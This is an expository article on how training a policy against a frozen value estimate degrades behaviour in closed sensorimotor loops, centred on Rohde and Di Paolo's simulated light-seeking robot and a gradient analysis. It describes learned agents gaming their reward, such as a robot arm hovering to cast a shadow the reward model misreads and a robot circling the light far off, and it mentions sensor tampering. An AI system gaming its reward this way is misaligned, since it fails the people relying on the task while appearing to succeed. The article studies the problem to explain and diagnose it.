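# How optimising a learned value estimate can degrade behaviour in a closed sensorimotor loop

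## Value estimates, tasks and closed sensorimotor loops

A value estimate is a number that a robot, an animal or a program computes to gauge how well it is doing at some task. Evolution or training shapes this estimate, so it can be wrong. A learner can use it as feedback, repeating whatever came before a high value and dropping whatever came before a low one. Sometimes performance then collapses while the value stays high or rises, even though the value tracked performance well before it was used for learning. *“Value Signals” and Adaptation* (Rohde and Di Paolo, 2006) describes a small, fully inspectable example in which a simulated robot lost its ability to seek light in this way.

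Most of the vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal. This section introduces the terms through one example, a robot arm in a kitchen with a camera on its wrist and an instruction to open a drawer.

### A robot that opens a drawer

The *objective* is the result the robot's owners want, such as a drawer open at least 20 centimetres. An *outcome measurement* checks this result without relying on anything the robot computes about its own performance. Here, it could be made with a ruler or a position sensor in the drawer's slide.

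The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. In this robot, it is a neural network that takes the latest camera image and joint angles and outputs motor commands. Training changes the robot's behaviour by changing the numbers inside the network.

The *reward* is the signal that training is meant to increase. If the drawer's slide has a sensor, the reward can be the distance the drawer has moved. Most kitchen drawers have no sensor, so the reward can instead come from a *reward model*, a learned function that scores the behaviour shown in camera images.

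A *critic* is also a learned function, but it estimates the total reward still to come from a given situation, and often for a candidate action as well. That total is usually r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the gripper has just closed on the handle, a reward model that scores how far the drawer is open should return a low number because the drawer is still shut, but a good critic should return a high one because a pull usually follows.

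Reward models and critics are both value estimates. Either can be *frozen*, which means that nobody updates it while the policy trains on it.

### Where value estimates come from

Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate who directed the Neurosciences Institute in New York, was an influential advocate of the idea that an organism carries its own standard of good and bad. His 1978 theory of neuronal group selection treats learning as something like natural selection inside a single brain. Behaviour varies, and some of the synapses (the connections between neurons) that took part in it grow stronger. The brain needs a criterion for which synapses to strengthen. Edelman called this criterion value and held that evolution had built it into the body.

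Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, illustrates the theory with Darwin III, a creature simulated on a supercomputer. It stayed in one place and had a movable eye and an arm with four joints. One of its inborn values was "seeing is better than not seeing". The simulation implemented this value by strengthening recently active synapses when something strongly stimulated the centre of the retina. After some experience with randomly moving objects, the eye came to track them and the arm came to reach out and touch them, although the program did not specify how to follow an object and no outside observer supplied a measure of error. Without its value networks, the simulation showed no convergent behaviour.

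In 1993, Olaf Sporns and Edelman described a value system for reaching that became active when the hand came close to the target. They took such systems to be "already specified during embryogenesis" (quoted in Rohde and Di Paolo). In this arrangement, one part of the nervous system produces behaviour but has no criteria for evaluating it, while another part scores the behaviour and is not changed by its own scores.

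Roboticists adopted the idea. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued in their 1999 textbook *Understanding Intelligence* that an autonomous agent needs some means of judging what is good for it. They also saw a trade-off between a very specific value system, which leaves little room for flexible behaviour, and a very general one, which hardly constrains behaviour at all. Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard (2005), in *New Robotics*, described the value system in terms close to reinforcement learning, as something that marks an action as good or bad and so raises or lowers the probability that the agent will repeat it. Pfeifer and Bongard (2006), in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, added that the assumptions about what is good typically go unquestioned for the agent's whole lifetime, which in the vocabulary above makes the value system a frozen estimate. They acknowledged that the principle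 was extremely vague and that the literature had reached no consensus on it. Value is also not limited to reward, since Krichmar and Röhrbein (2013), in *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots*, count curiosity, harm, novelty and uncertainty among the things that can carry a value signal.

Critics come from a more mathematical tradition, but the two traditions are closely related. In *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain*, Friston (2012) recalls pointing out to Edelman's group the formal links between value learning and dynamic programming, a technique that computes the long-run value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. A critic learns to estimate the same quantity from experience. After each step, training moves the critic's earlier prediction towards the sum of the reward received and the critic's prediction for the new situation, so part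 of the training target is itself a prediction.

Reward models learn from people. In one common method, people watch two clips of a robot and pick the better one, and engineers train the model to score the preferred clip higher. Another method needs only video, such as a recording of somebody opening a drawer. Late frames get higher targets than early frames, and a network learns to estimate progress from the image. Engineers now train robots with visual reward models of this kind.

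### Why a loop differs from a fixed set of data

Suppose engineers test the drawer robot's reward model on a thousand stored photographs and it judges 950 correctly. Repeating the test will give the same result, because the model's outputs cannot change the photographs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way of training such a network as passive, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and contrasts it with methods that learn by interacting.

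The robot works in a *closed sensorimotor loop*, in which its actions change what it senses next, and what it senses determines its next action. When the arm moves, the wrist camera moves with it and captures a new image, so the policy's actions determine which images it is scored on. Training that reinforces high scores therefore makes high-scoring images more common. Some of these images score high because the drawer is open and others because the reward model scores them too highly, and training has no way to favour the first kind over the second.

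A wrist camera moves whenever the arm does, whatever the reason for the movement. *Active perception* is the narrower case in which the agent acts in order to change what it senses. *Revisiting Active Perception* (2016) requires the agent to know why it wishes to sense, and then to choose what to perceive and how, when and where to do so. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) lists situations that call for active perception, such as when one object hides another or when the camera cannot inspect part of the task from its current position. The drawer robot might lean to one side to check whether the drawer has come out. In *Act, Sense, Act* (2026), the result of such a look determines what the robot does next, so a robot that finds its target on the left grasps it with the left hand.

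Value can be easier to estimate when an agent's own movements shape its input. Pfeifer and colleagues argue that coordinated movement structures what an agent senses, producing correlated patterns that are stable at least briefly and therefore much easier to sort into categories. If the arm always approaches the drawer in the same way, one crude visual cue may be enough to distinguish open from shut.

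But different situations in the world can produce the same sensor reading, which is called *perceptual aliasing*. For example, a dark band above the drawer front might sometimes be the gap of an open drawer and sometimes the shadow of the robot's forearm on a closed one, with the two looking identical to the camera. No function of that image alone can distinguish them. The best available estimate is a *calibrated* one, which equals the average true success among the cases that share the reading. If S is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 when it is shut, a calibrated estimate for the image x is V(x) = E[S | x], the expected value of S given that image.

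Suppose the robot makes 100 attempts before training. In 90 of them it pulls on the handle; the drawer opens 40 times, and the gripper slips off the other 50. In the remaining 10 attempts, the arm comes to rest above the drawer and casts its shadow. The dark band therefore appears in 50 attempts, and the drawer is open in 40 of those, so the calibrated estimate is 0.8 for images with the band and 0 for images without it. Averaged over all 100 attempts, the estimate is 0.40, which equals the true success rate, so it would test very well on these data.

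Suppose we now freeze the estimator and use its output to reinforce behaviour. An attempt to pull earns 0.8 when the drawer opens and nothing when the gripper slips, or about 0.36 on average. Hovering earns 0.8 every time. Training therefore favours hovering, until the robot hovers in 90 attempts out of 100 and pulls in 10, of which roughly four succeed. The dark band now appears in about 94 attempts, the average estimate has risen from 0.40 to about 0.75, and the success rate has dropped from 40 per cent to 4. The estimator did not change and received no unfamiliar images. The dark band had coincided with an open drawer four times in five only because of how the arm moved before this training.

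Training can also lead the policy to inputs that the value estimate was not trained on. For example, the arm might move its camera so close to the cabinet that wood grain fills the frame. A network trained on ordinary views of drawers will still output a value for this image, and if that value happens to be high, reinforcement will make the arm return to that position more often.

### Four conditions

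The phenomenon, then, is a particular combination of events:

1. Before any training on it, the estimate tracked the objective, so that high values went with success and low values with failure.
2. Training or selection then uses the estimate to reinforce behaviour.
3. The estimate stays high or rises.
4. Success falls below its earlier level, according to an outcome measurement that does not use the estimate.

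All four conditions have to hold. An estimate that never tracked success is a poor estimate. If an estimate isn't used for reinforcement, its errors can mislead only the people who read it and don't affect the robot's behaviour. If the estimate falls along with performance, the failure to learn is visible, and an engineer watching the curve would stop the run. In a milder case, the estimate rises while success stays flat, which wastes training time but doesn't make the robot any worse at opening drawers.

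Experiments do not always report every measurement this definition requires. Rohde and Di Paolo, for instance, plotted their robot's light-seeking performance and the accuracy of its value estimate, but not the estimate itself.

### Failures that look similar

Designers can also write a bad reward by hand. Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot with the goal of minimising visible clutter, which could lead it to hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. The formula works as written, since visible clutter does go down. More data would not correct it, because it was not learned from data, so the designers would have to write a different formula. The value estimates discussed here, by contrast, did represent success over the behaviour that originally shaped them. The distinction is not always sharp. The programmers of Darwin III wrote "seeing is better than not seeing" into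 the simulation by hand, as a substitute for what evolution would have supplied, so it is a fixed formula in the code even though the theory treats it as an evolved value.

Tampering with the reward hardware is a separate problem. For example, a cabinet might have a contact switch that closes when the drawer slides out, and an arm might learn to press the switch with one finger while the drawer stays shut. The robot then gets the reward by interfering with the sensor. In the shadow example, the arm touches nothing, and the camera, network and wiring all work as they did at the start. The distinction is less clear with a wrist camera, because the same device is used for seeing and for scoring. Turning the camera to an angle that raises the score is ordinary movement, so the fault lies in the value estimate. Knocking the camera off its mount, so that it points at a picture of an open drawer,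 would be tampering.

A policy can also learn the wrong goal while every reward it receives is correct. Suppose that sensors in the slides register exactly which drawer has opened, but every training instruction concerns the top drawer. "Open the drawer in the instruction" and "open the top drawer" then earn identical rewards, so training doesn't favour either goal. If someone later asks for the bottom drawer, the robot may open the top one. The sensors would correctly score that attempt as a failure, whereas the hovering arm receives a high score for failing.

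## The light-seeking robot experiment

Rohde and Di Paolo's robot is a simulated disc, four units across, that drives on two wheels over an empty plane. Its task is to drive to a light that appears somewhere on the plane and to output a number between 0 and 1 that tracks how well the approach is going. In the first experiment, nothing in the robot uses this number. Rohde and Di Paolo wanted to see how a value estimate might arise in a working robot before testing what happens when the estimate guides learning.

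A genetic algorithm produced the controller by testing a population of controllers, keeping the best ones, copying them with random changes and repeating this over many generations. In *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) explain that this method, called evolutionary robotics, is appealing because the experimenter specifies only what the robot must achieve, so the search can find a mechanism that nobody would have thought of. *Evolutionary Robotics*, a survey of the field, also lists "minimal (or controllable) prejudices" among the method's advantages. An engineer would certainly not have designed the estimator that evolved in this experiment.

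### Two sensors that cannot measure distance

The robot has a left and a right light sensor. Each outputs 1 when the light is inside its field of view and 0 otherwise, regardless of distance. Each field is 180 degrees wide. The two fields point 60 degrees to the left and right of the robot's heading, with a little random noise, so they overlap in a wedge ahead of the robot and leave an equally wide gap behind it.

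That allows four readings: both sensors on, left only, right only, and neither. A light 5 units away and a light 100 units away produce the same reading if they lie in the same direction, so this robot cannot avoid perceptual aliasing.

The controller is a small neural network. Each neuron i has an activation aᵢ that changes continuously:

τᵢ · daᵢ/dt = −aᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(aⱼ + bⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, bⱼ is a constant offset, and Iᵢ is the neuron's sensor input, if any. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Slow neurons or connections that loop back can give such a network memory, and the genetic algorithm could use both. It could also add as many as five hidden neurons between the sensors and the outputs.

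Two output neurons drive each wheel. One pushes the wheel forwards and the other brakes it, and the wheel's speed depends on the difference between them. A fifth output neuron produces the value estimate, E. The simulation does not allow connections out of output neurons, so E cannot influence how the robot moves.

### The two fitness terms

In each trial the robot faced four to six lights, one after another, each in a random direction and 40 to 120 units away. A dark period of random length came first, so that an estimator could not score well just by producing the same rising curve every time. The genetic algorithm scored each of its 30 controllers by

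F = F_D · F_E + 0.001 · F_D

where F_D measures light-seeking and F_E measures the accuracy of the estimate. Because the two terms multiply, a robot that does only one job well scores next to nothing. The small extra term gives early robots some credit for approaching the light, since evolving both abilities from scratch is difficult. Over six trials the worst one contributes about half of the final score, which favours robots that cope with every arrangement of lights.

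The light-seeking term is

F_D = (1 − M²) · (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ max(0, 1 − d(t)/d(t₀)) dt

where d(t) is the distance to the light at time t, t₀ is the moment when the light last moved, and T is the length of the trial. If a light appears 80 units away and the robot is now 20 units from it, the expression inside the integral equals 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. If the robot is further away than when it started, the expression equals 0. F_D averages this over the trial, so a robot scores best by arriving early and staying. M reflects how much the robot turns to one side on balance, and it can lower the score by about 6 per cent at most. F_D is an outcome measurement, because it depends on where the robot and the light are and not on E.

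The accuracy term is

F_E = √[ max(0, 1 − e(E, d)/e(d̄, d)) · max(0, 1 − e(Ė, ḋ)/e(0, ḋ)) ]

where e(x, y) is the total squared difference between two curves over the trial, d̄ is the average of d, and the dotted symbols are rates of change, smoothed over 250 time steps. The first factor compares E with a constant guess equal to the trial's average. It equals 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one that does no better than the constant. The second factor makes the same comparison for changes, against the guess that nothing ever changes. A good estimator therefore has to get both the level and the ups and downs right.

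The symbol d cannot mean the same thing in both formulas. In F_D it is the distance, which can exceed 120 units. E never exceeds 1, so if d were also a distance in F_E, the trial's average would always be a far better guess than E, and practically every robot would score zero. The plots also show d on the same scale from 0 to 1 as E, and Rohde and Di Paolo write that d "drops to 0" when the light jumps to a new place, which is when the distance increases. In F_E and the plots, d must therefore stand for nearness, though they do not state this change of meaning. The most plausible definition of nearness is the expression inside the integral of F_D, which is 0 when a light has just appeared and close to 1 when the robot has reached it. Below, "nearness" refers to that expression and d to the distance.

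### How the robot reaches the light

Rohde and Di Paolo chose one of the evolved controllers to analyse because it was simple and because it estimated its performance in the way that evolved most often. The detailed results therefore come from a single robot, and robots with other strategies might have behaved differently.

The robot's network has no hidden neurons, loops or slow neurons, so it does little more than react to the current sensor reading. The directions in the table follow from the sensor angles.

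| Direction of the light | Sensors on | Movement | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, or no light at all | Neither | Slowly forwards, turning slightly right | About 0 |
| 30 to 150 degrees to the right | Right only | Sharper right turn | About 0 |
| Within 30 degrees of straight ahead | Both | Almost straight, drifting slightly right | About 0.5 |
| 30 to 150 degrees to the left | Left only | Left turn | About 0.8 |

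The robot steers by releasing brakes on its wheels. Input from the right sensor releases the brake on the left wheel, which speeds up and turns the robot right. Input from the left sensor releases the brake on the right wheel, which turns the robot left. With both brakes off, the robot drives nearly straight.

The estimator is even simpler. It consists of one neuron with an excitatory connection from the left sensor and an inhibitory one from the right. Once the neuron has settled, its output is approximately

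E = σ(b + w_L·S_L − w_R·S_R)

where S_L and S_R are the two readings. The outputs in the table fit this form: σ(1.4) is about 0.8 and σ(0) is 0.5, so switching on the right sensor subtracts about 1.4 before the squeeze. Rohde and Di Paolo put the rule in words as "seeing on the left eye is good", while seeing on the right, or not at all, is bad. Taken by itself this makes no sense, since a light on the left is no nearer than a light on the right. Yet E followed nearness closely throughout most of the trial that they plotted.

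The robot's route explains this. Suppose a new light appears far away on the right. Only the right sensor is on, E is about 0, and the robot turns right until the light enters the front wedge and the left sensor also comes on. E is now about 0.5 and the robot drives almost straight, but it drifts to the right, so the light slides towards its left side. When the light is more than 30 degrees to the left, the right sensor goes off, E jumps to 0.8, and the robot makes a short left turn that brings the light back into the front wedge. This cycle repeats, so the robot approaches in nearly straight segments joined by short left turns, with the light always ahead and a little to the left. Once it arrives, it circles anticlockwise around the light, with only the left sensor on and E at its maximum.

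Each sensor reading usually occurs at a particular stage of the robot's journey. The left sensor stays on once the approach begins, so if it is off, the robot has not yet found the light. This mostly happens when the light has just moved far away. Both sensors are on during the straight parts of the journey, and the left sensor alone is on for long periods only at the end.

### How three output levels can track a distance

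Rohde and Di Paolo add that the straight segments get shorter as the robot nears the light, so E, averaged over a stretch of time, rises gradually. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the robot always moves at speed v, drifts to the right at rate δ when both sensors are on, and turns left at rate ω when only the left sensor is on. When the light is 30 degrees to the robot's left at distance d, the robot's forward motion shifts the light's direction further left at a rate of v·sin 30°/d, or v/(2d), which is faster the closer the light is.

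During a straight segment the light therefore slides left at a rate of δ + v/(2d). During a left turn it slides back at ω − v/(2d). To keep the light near the 30-degree edge, these movements must cancel out over time, and this determines the fraction p of the time that the robot spends turning left:

p = (δ + v/(2d)) / (ω + δ)

Since E is 0.8 in the turns and 0.5 in between, its average is 0.5 + 0.3p. As d shrinks, p grows, and it reaches 1 when d = v/(2ω). At that distance the left turn can no longer bring the light back into the front wedge, so the right sensor stays off and the robot circles.

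Neither sensor measures distance, but E reflects the rhythm of the robot's turns, which depends on distance. The formula also contains v, ω and δ, which are parameters of the robot's steering, so if the steering changes, the same average estimate corresponds to a different distance.

Even with the original steering, E did not always match the robot's nearness to the light. Near the end of the plotted trial, the light happened to jump into the robot's left field of view. Nearness dropped to 0, but the robot immediately began its approach and E stayed fairly high. Under the formula for F_E, this is an error. Rohde and Di Paolo prefer to see E as better than their own measure in this case, because it expressed "justified optimism" that the robot would soon be at the light. On that reading, E works partly like a critic. The optimism was justified only because this robot, with the light on its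 left, then drove towards it.

### Selecting robots by the estimate

In the second experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo used the same robot but let only three connection strengths change, those from the sensors to the motor neurons. They ran the genetic algorithm again with E in place of the fitness F. The connections into the estimator stayed fixed, so E was a frozen estimate.

The experiment used evolution in place of learning. In Edelman's theory, selection works within one brain, but here it acted on whole robots across generations, and no single robot learned anything. Rohde and Di Paolo treat the two as analogous. The substitution probably matters little to the main point, because both processes keep changes in the connections that lead to a higher E. But generations don't convert into an amount of practice for one robot or animal, so the speed of the decline across generations is a poor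 guide to how fast a learner would decline.

Light-seeking deteriorated quickly, although the three connection strengths changed only slightly. The estimate also became less accurate. After 50 generations the robot avoided the light. Di Paolo and colleagues describe it as moving around the light in a large circle, "because this is the behavior that optimizes value system output".

A large circle scores so well because of the geometry of the sensors. E is about 0.8 whenever the light is between 30 and 150 degrees to the robot's left, at any distance. Within that range, the score is the same whether the robot moves towards the light at 87 per cent of its speed (at 30 degrees), gets no closer (at 90 degrees) or moves away (beyond 90 degrees). A real approach scores lower because its straight segments score only 0.5.

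The simplified calculation above suggests what selection could have acted on. A slower left turn (a smaller ω) raises p, and with it the average estimate, at every distance. It also widens the final circle, whose radius is v/ω. The table gives three cases with invented but reasonable numbers: a speed of 0.5 units per time step, a drift of 0.005 radians per step, and a light that starts 80 units away and 30 degrees to the left and stays there for 700 steps.

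| Rate of left turn (radians per step) | Radius of the circle | Average E | Average nearness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 units | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 50 units | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 0.003 | 167 units | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In the last case the robot sweeps past the light and away from it, with the light on its left the whole time. The estimate has risen by only 0.05, but nearness has fallen by about three quarters. A genetic algorithm that ranks robots by E will still select the wide circle, because a small advantage is enough if it is consistent. The evolved robot may have changed differently, since other changes to the steering, such as a stronger drift to the right, would also raise E.

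Rohde and Di Paolo did not plot E itself, but it is fairly safe to infer that E stayed high or rose, since the genetic algorithm selected for E and the resulting behaviour keeps it near its maximum. The fall in F_E is weaker evidence than it may seem. F_E compares the estimate with a constant guess. If a robot never gets closer to the light, nearness stays at about 0, so a constant guess is almost perfect and F_E would be low for nearly any estimate, whether too high or too low.

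They also show a single run of this experiment and do not state how often they repeated it. One run is enough to show that the effect exists, and the mechanism makes it easy to see why other runs should have the same result. But it does not show how often a different robot with a different estimation rule would have kept its ability to find the light.

### Semantic drift

Rohde and Di Paolo use the term *semantic drift* to describe how the behaviour that the value system rates as successful gradually ceases to be light-seeking. The estimator gave the same output for the same reading before and after selection on E, but the reading indicated something different because the robot now moved differently. A light on the left only had usually meant that the robot had arrived or was making a short correction on its way, but after selection it meant that the robot was circling at a distance.

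Di Paolo and colleagues describe the process as a loop. Activity in the value system changes the behaviour, which changes what that activity stands for, and the activity then changes the behaviour again. They also apply the term to living bodies, using the example of a patient who takes rising doses of a drug until the body cannot survive without a substance that would once have killed it. In both cases, a part of the system keeps working as before while its relation to success or survival changes.

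The robot's drift had a consistent direction. Because its estimator was frozen, selection pushed every generation towards having the left sensor on and the right one off. At first this push partly matched the task, since a robot circling close to the light also has only its left sensor on. It stopped matching when the steering changed enough to produce the same reading far from the light.

Di Paolo and colleagues call the deterioration "hardly surprising", given how the value system works. Anyone who had seen the rule for E could have predicted that selecting for it would be a bad idea, though the plot of E against nearness alone gave every reason to trust it. The general mathematics of such cases does not depend on light sensors, but it is unusually easy to trace in this robot because the robot has so few parts.

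### Estimation with fixed and with changing behaviour

A further set of runs began with the finding that robots evolved both to find the light and to judge their own performance were clearly worse at finding it than robots evolved only for that. Rohde and Di Paolo suspected that a robot must move less efficiently in order to judge how it is doing.

To test this, they started with robots that were already good at light-seeking and evolved an estimator for them. The steering stayed fixed in one condition and continued to evolve with the estimator in the other. On average, both light-seeking and estimation were better when the steering was fixed. They had expected coevolution to do better, because it could adjust the robot's movements to make estimation easier. In the example runs, which cover about 2,000 generations, the coevolving robots' scores were much noisier, and good solutions repeatedly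 deteriorated.

Their explanation is that a good estimate is very sensitive to noise in behaviour. Each mutation of the steering slightly changes what the sensor readings correlate with, so an estimator that suited the old steering becomes less accurate. They think this also explains why light-seeking decayed so fast in the second experiment.

The result for estimation is more informative than the result for light-seeking. The robots with fixed steering began as good light-seekers and no mutation could make them worse, whereas the others could lose some of that ability. But the others could also adapt their movements to help estimation, and their estimation still suffered. Part of the difference might simply be because a search is easier with fewer numbers to adjust. Rohde and Di Paolo don't report the number of runs or how much the results varied.

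Sensitivity to noise does not fully explain the decay under selection for E either. In that experiment, random mutations disturbed the match between the readings and the task while selection favoured robots with only the left sensor on. A run with the same mutations but randomly chosen parents would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such run. The final behaviour suggests that selection caused much of the decay, because random disturbance would probably have led to some form of clumsy steering, and only by luck to the particular behaviour that maximises E.

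One robot in these runs found the light in a way that did not seem to permit any estimate of its performance. This fits the mechanism described earlier. If a robot kept the light straight ahead throughout, both sensors would always be on, and their readings would hold no information about how far it had come. How well such sensors can support a value estimate depends on how the robot moves, so good light-seeking does not guarantee that an estimate is possible.

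### An estimator that helps to steer

The estimator neuron had no effect on the first robot's behaviour. Rohde and Di Paolo also evolved robots in which the neuron could send connections to other neurons, to find out what role it would evolve. Most often it evolved an excitatory connection to itself, which improved the estimate but made no difference to light-seeking.

In some of the robots that used the familiar strategy, however, light-seeking depended heavily on the estimator neuron. Its activity was roughly the inverse of the right sensor's, high when the light was outside that sensor's field of view and low when it was inside. This signal helped start the left turns. Rohde and Di Paolo write that the neuron "serves to inhibit the right motor", but slowing the right wheel would turn the robot right, so they presumably mean that it inhibits the brake on that wheel.

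Inside the network, the neuron passed an inverted copy of one sensor's signal to a wheel. Its output still matched the robot's progress, since that was one of the two things evolution had selected for. An observer who recorded the neuron while the robot approached a light would see its activity rise with success, and might well conclude that it evaluates behaviour. Rohde and Di Paolo infer that a match between neural activity and something meaningful in behaviour "may well be plainly accidental", and they base part of their wider case against separate value systems on this.

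## Why an accurate estimate fails when behaviour changes

In the light-seeking robot, selecting for a high estimate changed what each sensor reading indicated. The same can happen with any frozen estimate that scores an agent's sensor readings, even one that is exactly right when training begins. A short calculation shows why.

### The term missing from the gradient

Let d(o) be the share of its time that the agent spends with the sensor reading o, and q(o) the average success during that time. Overall success is then

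J = Σₒ d(o) q(o)

Both factors depend on the policy. If the robot's steering changes, the left sensor alone may be on more often, which changes d. The robot may also be further from the light when this happens, which changes q.

A frozen estimate puts a fixed number e(o) in place of q(o), so training on it increases

Jₑ = Σₒ d(o) e(o)

Suppose e is perfectly calibrated for the starting policy, so that e(o) = q(o) for every reading. J and Jₑ are then equal. Now suppose training makes a small change to one of the policy's parameters, θ, such as the strength of a connection. By the product rule, the two quantities change at the rates

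dJ/dθ = Σₒ (∂d(o)/∂θ) q(o) + Σₒ d(o) (∂q(o)/∂θ)

dJₑ/dθ = Σₒ (∂d(o)/∂θ) e(o)

Since e equals q at the start, the rate for the estimate matches the part of the true rate that comes from changes in d. It lacks the part that comes from changes in q:

Σₒ d(o) (∂q(o)/∂θ)

The estimate's gradient omits how much the value of each sensor reading changes when a policy parameter changes, weighted by how often the agent encounters that reading. The gradient has one entry for each parameter, of which there may be millions, and every entry lacks this term.

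A better-fitted estimate would not help, because even unlimited data from the starting policy would only give engineers q(o), which e(o) already equals. To find the missing term, they have to measure how actual success changes when the behaviour changes.

The missing term can also be positive, in which case success rises faster than the estimate. In one common situation, it works against the estimate. This happens when earlier training on the objective has left the policy at a peak, where no small change improves it. Then dJ/dθ is zero for every parameter, so the missing term must exactly cancel the estimate's gradient. If that gradient is not zero, training on the estimate will move the policy off the peak. Success falls slowly at first, because the top of a peak is nearly flat, and then faster.

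### A worked example with invented numbers

The estimates 0, 0.5 and 0.8 below are the light-seeking robot's approximate outputs. The other numbers are invented, as is the assumption that each output equals the average nearness for its reading.

| Sensors on | Share of time | Estimate | Average nearness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right only, or neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left only | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

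The average estimate is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, which equals the average nearness. An engineer who checked the estimator on this robot would find no error.

Now suppose the robot circles far from the light with only its left sensor on. The estimate is 0.8 all the time, but average nearness is 0.1. The estimate has risen by 0.25 and success has fallen by 0.45. For a large change like this one, the exact accounting is

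J₁ − J₀ = Σₒ (d₁(o) − d₀(o)) q₀(o) + Σₒ d₁(o) (q₁(o) − q₀(o))

where 0 marks the old behaviour and 1 the new. Spending more time with a reading that used to be worth 0.8 contributes +0.25. The fall in the worth of that reading from 0.8 to 0.1 contributes −0.70. The frozen estimate registers only the +0.25.

A less drastic change can also cause the failure. Suppose the robot spends a fraction t of its time in the distant orbit and behaves normally for the rest.

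| Time in orbit (t) | Left sensor alone on | Nearness when it is | Average estimate | Average nearness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

From t = 0 onward, the estimate rises at a rate of 0.25 as t grows, while nearness falls at a rate of 0.45. Every entry in the estimator is correct at t = 0, so accuracy at the starting point doesn't guarantee that even the first step goes in the right direction.

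### Why the worth of a reading depends on the policy

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out the theory for agents whose sensors do not reveal the complete state of the world. In their model, each state s produces the reading o with a probability P(o | s) that depends only on the sensors. The reverse probability, that the world is in state s when the reading is o, depends on the policy π as well:

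P_π(s | o) = P(o | s) P_π(s) / P_π(o)

Here P_π(s) is how often the policy brings about state s, and P_π(o) is how often it meets the reading. Singh and colleagues define the value of a reading as the average value of the states behind it, weighted by these probabilities:

V_π(o) = Σₛ P_π(s | o) V_π(s)

The decomposition's q(o) has the same form, with success at the present moment in place of V_π(s). In the light-seeking robot, selection changed P_π(s | o) but not P(o | s).

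The policy appears twice in the definition of V_π(o), which Singh and colleagues call a "dual effect". A new policy changes how often a given reading comes from each state. It also changes the value of each state, because that value includes future rewards, which depend on what the agent does next. A frozen critic can therefore go out of date in both ways. A frozen reward model that scores only the present moment is affected by the first change but not the second, because its scores don't include future rewards.

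The smallest example from Singh and colleagues has two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that alternates between A and B, starting with the rewarded action, receives R at every step, so an estimator trained on its record would correctly assign R to both actions. If a new policy is trained on these estimates while they are frozen, always choosing A scores as well as alternating. But an agent that always chooses A receives R at most once and then −R at every step. If the agent chooses at random, A gives 0 on average. The value of A for the same observation is therefore R, 0 or −R, depending on the rest of the agent's behaviour, and R can be arbitrarily large. Singh and colleagues use this example to argue that even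 a little perceptual aliasing can do a lot of damage.

They also prove a result about Q-learning, a standard method for training a critic that scores each action. When the sensors reveal the full state, Q-learning reaches the same correct values whatever policy collects the data, provided that the policy keeps trying every action in every state. When readings are aliased, the values depend on the policy that collected the data. Two engineers could therefore train the same critic in the same world and get different values for the same image because their robots explored differently.

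### Changed meanings and unfamiliar inputs

So far e has been correct for every reading that the starting policy met. A trained policy can also reach readings that it never met. In that case, the gap between the estimate and true success has two parts:

Jₑ − J = Σ_familiar d₁(o)(q₀(o) − q₁(o)) + Σ_unfamiliar d₁(o)(e(o) − q₁(o))

The sum over familiar readings comes from changed meanings, because readings the estimate was right about now accompany different situations. The sum over unfamiliar readings comes from extrapolation, because the training data never tied e(o) to success for those readings.

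The light-seeking robot has only four possible readings, and all of them occur during its normal approach. The sum over unfamiliar readings therefore has no terms, and the failure comes entirely from changes in what the readings mean. A robot with a camera, by contrast, hardly ever receives exactly the same image twice. A "familiar" image then has to be one that is close enough to the training images for the network's output to remain accurate, and nobody can draw that boundary precisely.

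The two parts need different checks. An alarm that goes off when an image looks unlike the training images can catch extrapolation, but it would have stayed silent throughout the light-seeking robot's decline. A larger and more varied set of training images also helps with extrapolation, but not when one reading is worth 0.8 under one policy and 0.1 under another, because no single number is right for both.

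### Low average error does not ensure good behaviour

Unfamiliar inputs are the extreme case of a broader problem with rare ones. Suppose that q(o) is the same under every policy, so readings don't change meaning, and that the estimate is right except for one reading that turns up once in a thousand under the starting policy. There, e is 1 but true success is 0. The average error on data from that policy is only 0.001, which would look excellent in testing. But if the agent can learn to produce that reading all the time, training on e will lead it to do so, and success will drop to 0. An even smaller average error gives no protection, because the same failure can occur with a reading that turns up once in a million.

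Limiting how much the behaviour changes limits the damage. Let η be the average size of the error on the starting data, and suppose no reading becomes more than C times as common as it was. Then J and Jₑ differ by at most Cη. If training finds the policy with the highest Jₑ within this limit, its true success is at most 2Cη below the best possible within the limit. With η = 0.001 and C = 5, the loss is at most 0.01. With C = 1,000, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because success scores lie between 0 and 1. If the new behaviour produces images that never occurred in the starting data, no finite C exists.

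The bound depends on the assumption that q is fixed. In the worked example, η is 0 and no reading becomes more than twice as common, so the bound would rule out any gap if q were fixed. But q changes, and the gap is 0.7.

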